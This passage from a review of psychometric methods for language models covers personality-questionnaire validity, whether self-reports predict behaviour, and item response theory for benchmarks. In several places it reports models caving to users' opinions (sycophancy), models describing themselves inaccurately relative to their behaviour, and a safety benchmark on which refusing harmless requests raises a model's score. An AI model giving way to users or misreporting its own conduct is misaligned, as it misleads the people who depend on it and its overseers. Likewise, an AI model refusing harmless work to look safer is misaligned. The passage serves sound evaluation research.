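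Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk preference, including lottery choices, in which a model might favour whichever option has a certain label. The fewer reverse-keyed items a measure had, the more consistent the models appeared, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 measures. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 where nearly all items ran in the same direction, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced measures. A model that agrees with everything would therefore look like a consistent risk-taker on a scale such as the General Risk Propensity Scale, whose eight items all describe a liking for risk.

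The bias share is a ratio, so it could also be high because the models have similar traits. Developers train their models towards much the same helpful character, which may leave few real differences for a questionnaire to detect. The ten proprietary models showed no more bias than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Models in the full panel were generally small, with a median size of 7.5 billion parameters. The results are strong evidence against using these questionnaires to rank models by personality, but weaker evidence about whether any one model has stable dispositions.

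### The evidence in favour

The best case for human tests is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, published in revised form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They tested 18 models, each with 1,250 combinations of 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five instructions and five answer formats. In each combination, the model answered the 300-item questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues used, a second questionnaire with 44 items, and 11 tests of related properties such as aggression and creativity.

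The two strongest models, GPT-4o and Google's older Flan-PaLM 540B, did very well, with an alpha of at least 0.95 for every trait. Their scores for the same trait on the two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, which was 0.48 and 0.51 higher than the correlations between different traits. Agreeable profiles also scored lower on aggression, as agreeable people do. Models not trained to follow instructions mostly failed, with average correlations between the questionnaires close to zero.

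Indiscriminate agreement is unlikely to explain these results. On a balanced questionnaire, differences in the tendency to agree would lower alpha, so an alpha of 0.95 means that the model responded differently to the content of the items under different profiles. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' findings because Serapio-García and colleagues varied the biography and instructions given to one model, while Meyer and colleagues compared many models without any assigned character. A capable model can apparently play consistent characters even if the questionnaire reveals little about how it differs from other models. Serapio-García and colleagues call what they measure "synthetic" personality, and their evidence supports that narrower claim.

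They did not test invariance, and they considered factor analysis unsuitable, partly because they had reused the same biographies many times. They also argued that checking the factor structure was unnecessary if the scores passed the other tests of validity. Passing those tests may be enough for comparing one character with another, but a comparison with people depends on the loadings and intercepts. In an exploratory analysis, a little over 72% of the items loaded on the expected trait for the two best models, and fewer than 45% did for two weaker ones.

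*MindShift* (2025) makes a similar case for the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory. Prompts describing a strong tendency moved the scores of large models in the expected direction at least 95% of the time, and the paper concludes that the inventory is valid for language models. The result shows that the models could identify which answers fit the description, but an actor told to play a depressed character could also produce the right score without being depressed.

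Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, used a well-established questionnaire about accepting new technology. Four models and 248 people rated 13 statements about the usefulness and ease of use of Amazon's product recommendations and the intention to buy. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all items had loadings above 0.50 and every alpha was above 0.70. Llama 2 did not meet some of these criteria. The three properties were distinct in all four models' ratings, and usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy, as they did in people's ratings.

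However, the sizes of these effects differed. In people, the coefficient was 0.65 for ease of use and 0.22 for usefulness. In the models, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 for ease of use and from 0.30 to 0.46 for usefulness. A shop that relied on the models would try to make its recommendations more useful when, judging by the human answers, it should make them easier to use. Li and colleagues count this as a success because all the effects are positive and statistically significant, which is a low standard for agreement with people.

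The method may also have contributed to the high loadings. To get varied answers, Li and colleagues gave the model a random answer to the first question and showed it all earlier answers with each later question. All 13 statements are favourable to the shop, so a model that simply kept its answers similar to the first would produce high correlations. Including reverse-keyed items, here statements unfavourable to the shop, would have helped to distinguish this pattern from answers based on the statements' content.

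Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested invariance directly. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers as that person would. Of the four models in their first personality study, one reproduced the five expected groups of items regardless of how much information it received, and the others did so in some conditions. But the loadings did not match those of the human answers in any comparison. More than half of the items differed significantly, often because the twins' answers were more consistent with one another than real people's are.

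Researchers can get a closer match by building in the human pattern. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes a language model that receives numerical trait scores, drawn so that the traits correlate as they do in people. On items it was trained on, the model's loadings almost matched the human ones, with a congruence of 0.986, where 1 is a perfect match. On 20 new items, congruence fell to between 0.85 and 0.87, while two halves of a human sample had a congruence of 0.988 with each other on the same items.

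### How much of the argument survives

Scores based on norms or item weights get their meaning from a population, but not every measurement does. A thermometer tested on water also works on oil, because its builders understand how heat moves the mercury. Nobody has a comparable account of how extraversion produces an answer to a questionnaire item, so most of the evidence that a questionnaire measures extraversion has to come from the pattern of answers. Researchers can still collect that evidence for a new population, as Serapio-García and colleagues tried to do.

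Language models are not part of the human population, although they learn from human writing and can imitate people. Digital twins should be the most favourable case for a test built for people, but even their answers failed the test of equal loadings. The claim that models answer differently from people therefore has good support, although the differences shrink in capable models with an assigned character. A questionnaire score thus does not justify reporting that a chatbot is more agreeable than 80% of people. A developer could still use the questionnaire to check whether a new system prompt makes a chatbot describe itself as friendlier, because that compares the chatbot only with itself.

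### Absent, different or badly measured

A failure of invariance has at least three possible explanations: models may lack the trait, they may have a different one, or the items may not suit them. Peereboom and colleagues suspect that the traits may not exist in language models. Their data cannot establish this, because people, who do have personalities, would also produce arbitrary factors if they answered a questionnaire in a language they barely understood.

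The items themselves are a likely reason these measures have not shown stable differences. Meyer and colleagues note that many items presuppose a body or a will, such as "I like to go to parties", and they leave open whether models would show stable dispositions on a more suitable instrument. They propose reversing the answer scale for half of the items, a simple change that nobody has tried on these measures. This could separate response bias from traits without rewording the items. If well-balanced instruments written for AI systems also showed no stable differences, the case that models lack stable dispositions would be much stronger.

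Some evidence suggests that models differ from one another in ways that people don't. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores. It correlated at more than 0.9 with questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and difficulty controlling emotions. Models at one end were more likely to claim feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to give socially desirable answers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on this component, although they come from the same developer.

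A model's empathy score may therefore partly reflect its willingness to claim an inner life, which hardly varies among ordinary people. But human raters' judgments of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the items were related to the component. Some of the rest could come from the indiscriminate agreement that Meyer and colleagues found, because Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items by the models' own response patterns.

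Items written for AI systems produce different traits again. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a questionnaire with five factors, including responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity, which reappeared when the researchers split the data in half. None correlated significantly with a Big Five trait. But with only 25 models, even a correlation of 0.53 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so some overlap is quite possible. Direct questions and short scenarios meant to measure the same properties also ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07), so writing new items for AI systems does not by itself ensure validity.

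### Invariance between models

Tests can also lack invariance between AI systems. MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry, and Sühr and colleagues object to reading the average as general intelligence. Suppose a model scores 60% in both subjects, and further training on legal texts raises its law score to 70% but lowers its chemistry score to 55%. Its combined score on the 2,066 questions rises from 60% to about 68%. A customer who wants legal advice may be happy with that score, but it would mislead someone who takes it as a measure of general ability.

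The language of a test can also change the relative difficulty of its questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on translated questions with their results on the English originals. An average of 48.3% of the items showed differential functioning on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% did on MMLU. On these items, the probability of a correct answer shifted by an average of roughly 38 percentage points. Psychologists who find one or two such items can drop them or estimate their difficulty separately for each group, but when nearly half the items are affected, it is hard to say which ones should serve as the common standard.

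The same analysis could compare models trained on different data, but it needs many models in each group, and most developers have released only a few closely related ones. Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it, which Sühr and colleagues recommend to even out differences in preparation. This would suit a comparison of what models can learn to do, but a customer who will use a model as released also needs its score without the extra training.

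## Whether answers to questionnaires predict behaviour

A questionnaire that lacks measurement invariance between people and AI systems could still be useful if a model's answers predicted what the model does. For example, a firm choosing a coding agent could use the questionnaire if agents that describe themselves as cautious delete fewer files by mistake, whether or not they are cautious in the human sense. Asking an agent a few hundred questions costs far less than watching it work for weeks.

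Psychologists use the term criterion validity for the agreement between a score and an independently measured outcome, called the criterion. Researchers may measure the criterion at about the same time as the score or later.

### How strong a link to expect

Measurement error weakens the link between a questionnaire and an outcome, just as it does between two tests. To estimate the link without that error, researchers correct for attenuation:

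corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose a caution questionnaire with a reliability of 0.90 correlates at 0.30 with raters' judgments of how carefully agents work, and those judgments have a reliability of 0.40. Correcting for measurement error in both means dividing 0.30 by √(0.90 × 0.40), or 0.60, which gives a correlation of 0.50. A firm that plans to use the questionnaire should correct only for the raters' errors, which gives 0.30/√0.40, or 0.47, because the questionnaire's errors will still affect the firm's predictions. The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 25 models, the 95% interval around the observed 0.30 runs from −0.11 to 0.62. Dividing both limits by 0.60 gives an interval from −0.18 to just over 1, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

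Even in people, answers predict behaviour only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while stated intentions correlate with it at about 0.47. If both measures follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the person with the higher trait score in a random pair also shows more of the behaviour 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.47, the figure is 66%. Intentions predict behaviour better partly because they are measured with narrower questions, such as whether someone means to play a particular card game carefully rather than whether they are cautious in general.

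Courts and probation services use risk-assessment tools to score offenders on factors such as age, previous convictions and drug use. Criminologists validate these tools by scoring a group of people, following them for a year or more, and recording who reoffends. They usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Suppose three people with scores of 8, 6 and 3 reoffend and four with scores of 7, 4, 2 and 1 do not. The reoffender has the higher score in nine of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Widely used tools typically have AUCs between about 0.65 and 0.75.

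The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A tool that doubled everyone's estimated risk would keep the same AUC, so courts also need to know whether about 30% of the people with an estimated risk of 30% reoffend. The outcome is also measured imperfectly, because researchers learn of new offences mainly through arrests and convictions. Still, the outcome is real conduct after the assessment, an advantage that research on AI systems mostly lacks. An equivalent study of AI systems would score models before release and count incidents afterwards. The studies of language models below use test tasks as the outcome instead.

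### Twenty-five models and their human raters

The independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras ran the most direct test, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits in which language models are known to differ, such as flattery, needless refusals and unrequested detail. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

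Contreras kept 100 of the statements to measure the questionnaire's five factors. Responsiveness means adapting to the user, and deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness means turning down ambiguous requests, boldness means being original and opinionated, and verbosity means adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. The questionnaire did extremely well on the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher.

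To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which lets a model be opinionated without forcing it to be. Each model answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 responses in total. Three LLM judges rated the responses on the five properties, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people also rated a sample of 300 responses, with a median of 37 ratings per model. The correlations across the 25 models were as follows.

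| Property | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with LLM judges | Human ratings with LLM judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
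| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Human raters and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves were only weakly related to either set of ratings. The average correlation was 0.09, which means that someone who used the questionnaire to guess which of two models raters would score higher would be right about 53% of the time. The 95% interval for the average runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so a moderate link is unlikely. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises the average only to 0.15, so unreliability isn't the main reason the link is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

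Verbosity may be an exception. The questionnaire scores are almost perfectly repeatable, so the observed correlation could not be much higher than √0.31, or 0.56. It was 0.40. But the interval around that estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

The result for guardedness is less clear than it appears in the table. Contreras also counted phrases that signal a refusal. Self-reported guardedness correlated with this count at 0.39, with an interval that just includes zero, while the human ratings correlated at −0.42. Contreras discarded the count because it was inconsistent with the ratings. That is reasonable if the raters were right, but they may have been judging something other than refusal, such as a cautious tone.

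### Why borrowed trait words are not the explanation

Earlier studies found that models' personality scores predict little about their behaviour, but those studies used questionnaires written for people. Human traits such as extraversion may not describe how chatbots differ from one another. If so, a questionnaire about properties that models do have might predict their behaviour.

Contreras tested this by starting from the models' own habits. People and LLM judges rated the responses separately and came to similar conclusions about most of the five properties, so the properties do show up in what models write. The models also gave stable and distinct descriptions of themselves on the same properties, but these did not match their behaviour, so borrowed vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation. The format may also contribute, since asking a model to rate a statement from 1 to 5 may put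 it into a survey-answering mode that has little connection with ordinary conversation. Twenty requests may also have been too few to bring out some of the differences.

Replacing the human raters with LLM judges would have saved money but given a misleading result for responsiveness. Self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53, which most researchers would accept as evidence of validity, but with the human ratings at only 0.18. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation with the judges' ratings. Checking that several judges agree would not have exposed a bias they share with one another and with the models they rate. Such a bias could come from similar training, which may affect both how a model describes itself and what it rates highly as a judge.

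This evidence for a shared bias comes from one property out of five, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04) without correction for multiple tests. If self-reports, judges and people were all measuring a single property, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. Even so, a developer should check a self-report scale against people, because agreement between two automated measures cannot rule out an error that both share.

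### Questions about a specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that broad traits were too general to predict behaviour well and that narrower questions would predict it better. They used the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. Eleven models answered questions based on this theory about four tasks, and also completed a Big Five questionnaire.

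In the risk task, a model decides how many cards to turn over when some carry a penalty. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, sees someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again. The honesty task measures how closely a model's confidence in its factual answers matches their accuracy, and whether that confidence changes on review. The last task, an adaptation of the implicit association test, measures how strongly a model links social groups with stereotypes.

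For each task, the researchers defined two approaches, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain. Each question concerned one approach, and the behaviour score measured how well the model's behaviour matched it. The researchers varied the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). This gave 27 settings and, with two approaches, 54 observations per model. They calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour scores within each model and averaged it across models.

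| Task and type of question | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 without the implicit-bias task and 0.25 with it. The 0.40 figure is close to the human benchmark for intentions. The Big Five did much worse. Its best traits correlated at 0.06 to 0.07 with behaviour on the first three tasks, and only three of its 88 correlations were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

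When the questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour across the tasks. In the sycophancy task, the questions changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict, which suggests why the link was often lost. Models almost never gave way to the conflicting opinion while the questions about independent judgment were still visible, but some of them gave way in most cases without those questions. A safety audit that asked about sycophancy and tested for it in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often the deployed model gives way to its users.

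Self-reported honesty predicted behaviour better, but not equally well for all models. In separate conversations, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.15 or less for seven of the other eight models. A developer therefore can't assume that the average of 0.53 applies to its own model. Giving the models characters to play didn't restore the missing correlations. Their self-reports usually became more consistent between conversations, but the honesty correlation fell to 0.38.

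Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation for implicit bias as a sign that models trained to express unbiased intentions retain stereotyped associations, and they count it as agreeing with theory. A simpler explanation may be that the models' stereotyping hardly changed between conversations. If a model endorses unbiased judgment but gives the same stereotyped answers whatever the questions were about, its behaviour will go against the approach it endorses, and the correlation will be negative. Under either explanation, a buyer who trusted the stated intention would be misled.

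The 54 observations per model also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because much of the variation comes from the contrast between two approaches. As a check, the researchers tested whether a bigger gap between a model's answers about the two approaches went with a bigger gap in its behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 for risk but disappeared for sycophancy (−0.02), even within one conversation. The check doesn't work for honesty, because its two approaches are not opposites.

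### Sexism, racism and morality

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three established questionnaires and paired each with a task people might really give a chatbot. For the sexism questionnaire, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to a new city. For morality, they gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

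Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores, for example, tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. Correlations with the tasks were weakly positive or negative for morality and negative for both sexism and racism, so the models that appeared least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worst in the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

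Model size may partly explain the negative correlation for racism. Each model's score measured how much better off the neighbourhoods it recommended to white users were. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 0.01 and the 27B version 2.37. Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.86 in its 7B version to 3.21 in its 72B version. A model can only steer people by race if it has information about which neighbourhoods are rich, so a small model may look fair because it lacks it. Larger models may also be better at recognizing what a racism questionnaire is about. Size could then produce the negative correlation even if the questionnaire had no bearing on behaviour.

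The sexism task also has a flaw. The researchers counted words from published lists and treated a letter as stereotyped if it described women in "communal" terms such as warm or helpful. The communal list also contains "her" and "him", but not "his". A letter that mentions "her work" therefore scores higher than the same letter about a man, which would say "his work". This inflates every model's apparent sexism, probably by different amounts. The study still gives no reason to trust the questionnaires, but the claim that low scores go with worse behaviour needs a better test.

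Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with their likely replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Each request came with five prepared replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits. They calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, without grading free text, and ranked the values and traits for each model by this measure and by its questionnaire scores. Rankings from two questionnaires about the same values had an average correlation of 0.74, and rankings from two personality questionnaires had one of 0.77. The average correlations between questionnaire rankings and reply rankings were only 0.11 to 0.31. With five personality traits to rank, the result for a single model is weak evidence, but the difference between the two sets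 of correlations was significant across the eight models.

People's questionnaire scores did predict which of these replies they would identify with, so the replies had some relation to the traits. Song and colleagues think a model can give consistent and respectable answers because questionnaire items reveal what they measure. When they reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, the model's answers became less consistent.

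### Open answers and authoritarian views

The most encouraging result for questionnaires comes from *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies. *AuAu* presented statements from 15 human questionnaires in two formats. In the closed format, a model chose a point on the agreement scale. In the open format, it reasoned about the statement in its own words, and three LLM judges decided whether it agreed. The models also chose what to do in 120 short scenarios. The outcome measure was the share of authoritarian responses to 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues.

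| Measure | Correlation with realistic writing, 14 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Choices in scenarios | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Closed answers | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |

The intervals overlap too much to establish that open answers predict better than closed ones. Three of the 14 models (Grok 4.1, EuroLLM and GigaChat) had unusually high rates of authoritarian responses and could account for much of the correlation. When Einwiller and colleagues predicted each model's rate in the writing tasks from the other measures, they were off by 1.3 percentage points on average. That is a large error when the rates range from about 1% to 7.7%, and they conclude that precise results still require realistic tests.

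Open answers also resemble the outcome more closely than closed answers do, because the open answers and the outcome are both free text that language models graded. Versions of Google's Gemma 4 were a judge of the open answers and the sole judge of the writing tasks. Campbell and Fiske would have expected the shared method alone to produce some agreement. Contreras also found a possible bias between models and LLM judges, which is another reason to repeat this study with human raters.

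### Comparing models and comparing one model's answers

The findings on specific and general questions conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies compared different things. Contreras asked whether models that describe themselves as more guarded than other models are more guarded. Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether the same model behaves differently when its answers differ. The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Suppose model A rates its intention to take risks at 2 in one setting and 4 in another, and turns over 6 cards in the first and 10 in the second. Model B gives ratings of 3 and 5 in the same settings and turns over 4 and 8 cards. Within each model, a higher rating goes with more cards. But B has the higher average rating (4 against 3) and turns over fewer cards on average (6 against 8), so a buyer who used the ratings to find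 the more careful model would wrongly choose A.

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the 11 models with one another. On the honesty, sycophancy and risk tasks, the correlations between average answers and average behaviour ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, and only one of the six was distinguishable from zero. These results are close to Contreras's and give little support to the suggestion in their appendix that self-reports are useful for choosing between models. Their comparison also only partly tests the Big Five. Broad traits describe lasting differences between individuals, which a correlation within one model does not capture. Between models, higher neuroticism did go with less risk-taking (0.63), but higher openness went with more implicit bias (0.96), the opposite of what the researchers expected.

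Researchers still disagree about how to explain the gap. Contreras concludes that self-description and behaviour are largely disconnected in current models. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that training shapes both, so the two remain linked when the behaviour doesn't depend on the immediate conversation. The evidence for their view comes mostly from tests of honesty in a few models, and Contreras did not test that kind of honesty. It is also unclear whether narrower questions would help a buyer compare models. Contreras's items were specific to language models, but they asked about general habits, for which even the human benchmark is only about 0.20. However, that benchmark is for a single behaviour, and a questionnaire should be better at predicting ratings that cover 20 different requests.

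More models and better ratings would settle much of this. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as in that study and more than in any other included study. The models should answer specific questions in both open and closed form, in conversations separate from the tasks, and people should rate the results. Raising the reliability of the human verbosity ratings from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many ratings, by the standard formula for lengthening a test. That is roughly 330 per model, or 16,500 for 50 models. Contreras paid $2.50 for every six ratings, so the raters would cost around $7,000.

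## Scales, norms and pass marks

Even when a test's scores predict behaviour, someone has to decide what a particular score means. A model that answers 70% of one benchmark correctly may be weaker than a model that answers 40% of a harder one. The 70% also doesn't show whether the model is better than most others, or good enough to use in a hospital. Psychometricians build scales to account for difficulty, collect norms to compare test-takers, and set pass marks to define what is good enough.

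### A scale that allows for difficulty

Item response theory, the newer of the two main statistical theories of testing, places test-takers and items on the same scale. In its two-parameter version, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and the discrimination a determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. The zero and unit of the ability scale are arbitrary, so analysts usually set them so that the models used to fit the equation have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

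The information an answer gives about a model's ability also depends on a and b. It equals a²P(1 − P), which is highest when θ equals b and very low when the model is almost certain to get the question right or wrong. The table compares an easy question (a = 1, b = 0) with a hard one (a = 2, b = 2).

| Ability θ | P(correct), easy | P(correct), hard | Information, easy | Information, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
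| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with an ability of 2, ten questions like the hard one give a standard error of 0.32. Reaching the same precision would take about 95 easy questions.

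Two models can have the same raw score but different ability estimates. A model that gets only the easy question right has an estimated ability of about 1.05, and one that gets only the hard question right about 2.1, although with two questions both estimates have a standard error of about 1. In the two-parameter model, if two models answer the same questions, their estimates depend only on the summed discriminations of the questions they got right. The hard question counts double here because its discrimination, a, is 2, and not because it is hard, as people often assume.

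### Tests that adapt to the model

Which question is most informative depends on the model's ability, so computerized adaptive testing selects questions during the test. A program asks the question that is most informative at its current estimate of the model's ability, scores the answer, updates the estimate, and repeats until the standard error is small enough. The textbook chapter *Efficiency* points out that the questions must first be calibrated, which means estimating each question's a and b from other models' answers.

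Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a text, their adaptive test used an average of 41 questions out of about 5,600. Its ability estimates differed by 0.157 on average from those based on all the questions, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. This error was about twice what the stopping rule implied, since the test normally stopped at a standard error of 0.1, which should mean an average error of about 0.08. The method also has little advantage for estimating the percentage of correct answers. When the ability estimates were converted to percentages, the adaptive test was off by 2.0 points on HellaSwag and the 100 random questions by 2.4. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, random questions did slightly better.

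Adaptive testing is most useful when abilities vary a lot, as they do while a model is in training. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated questions on 102 models and then tested versions of six others saved at different points in training. With ten questions, they predicted each version's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method that uses ten fixed questions. The ability scale improved the predictions, while the adaptive choice of questions mainly made scores less erratic from one saved version to the next.

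In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmark. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. A developer who checks hundreds of saved versions of a model may want the ten-question adaptive test, but one deciding on a release can use 50 random questions, which need no calibration.

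Simpler statistics may also be enough to predict a full benchmark score from a few questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of doing this, and taking a random sample of questions and fitting a regression beat most of them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicted scores better than methods based on item response theory by fitting a regression to carefully chosen questions, with only 30 models for calibration.

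All these shortcuts assume that new models resemble old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that predictions were much less accurate for models stronger than those used for calibration. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024, the average error for later models was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Short tests are therefore least dependable for a new model that outperforms all earlier ones, which is often the one people most want to assess. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and noted that adaptive tests give each model different questions, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce.

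### Linking one test to another

Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers who want to follow progress have to connect old tests with new ones. Psychometricians call this linking, and it requires items or test-takers that the tests have in common. Suppose two tests share three questions. Separate analyses put their difficulties at 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and at −1, −0.5 and 0 on the new one. The conversion is then

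old ability = 2 × new ability + 2

and a model at 0.5 on the new scale would be at 3 on the old.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts benchmarks on one scale by using models that were tested on several of them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) connects generations of models through ten long-lived benchmarks, which rank the models similarly (a median correlation of 0.81). The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. The research group Epoch AI fixes them for its capabilities index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. A model at 160 leads GPT-5 by half as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call that model 7% more capable than GPT-5, just as it makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as warm as 10 °C.

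Skipping the linking step can distort a trend. The research group METR reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long skilled people take) that the system completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the horizons of seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A system with twice another's horizon on the old version would therefore have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, and a trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would seem to double every 5.8 months on the new one. Seven systems are too few to estimate this conversion precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

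### What the equation assumes

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability explains all the answers. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that this assumption may suit language models, because they all learn by predicting text. It does not suit safety tests, because in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data one factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained 77%. Tests of refusal and over-refusal fell at opposite ends of the same factor, which supports the suspicion that both measure readiness to refuse. Three of the eight benchmarks reward strict refusal and one penalises it, so a model could raise its average safety score by refusing harmless requests.

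The model also assumes that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one question does not help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this can fail even if a language model remembers nothing between questions. Two questions may depend on the same theorem, for example, or may both have leaked into the training data. A 40-question test made up of ten questions in four nearly identical versions each provides little more information than ten questions would. The formula treats all 40 as independent and gives a standard error about half as large as it should be.

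Each item must also have the same difficulty and discrimination for every test-taker. Earlier results on translated benchmarks showed that difficulty often changes with the language. Discrimination is even less stable. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the discriminations of the same mathematics problems had an average correlation of 0.10 between languages. An adaptive test that picks the most informative questions in English may therefore pick poor ones in Japanese.

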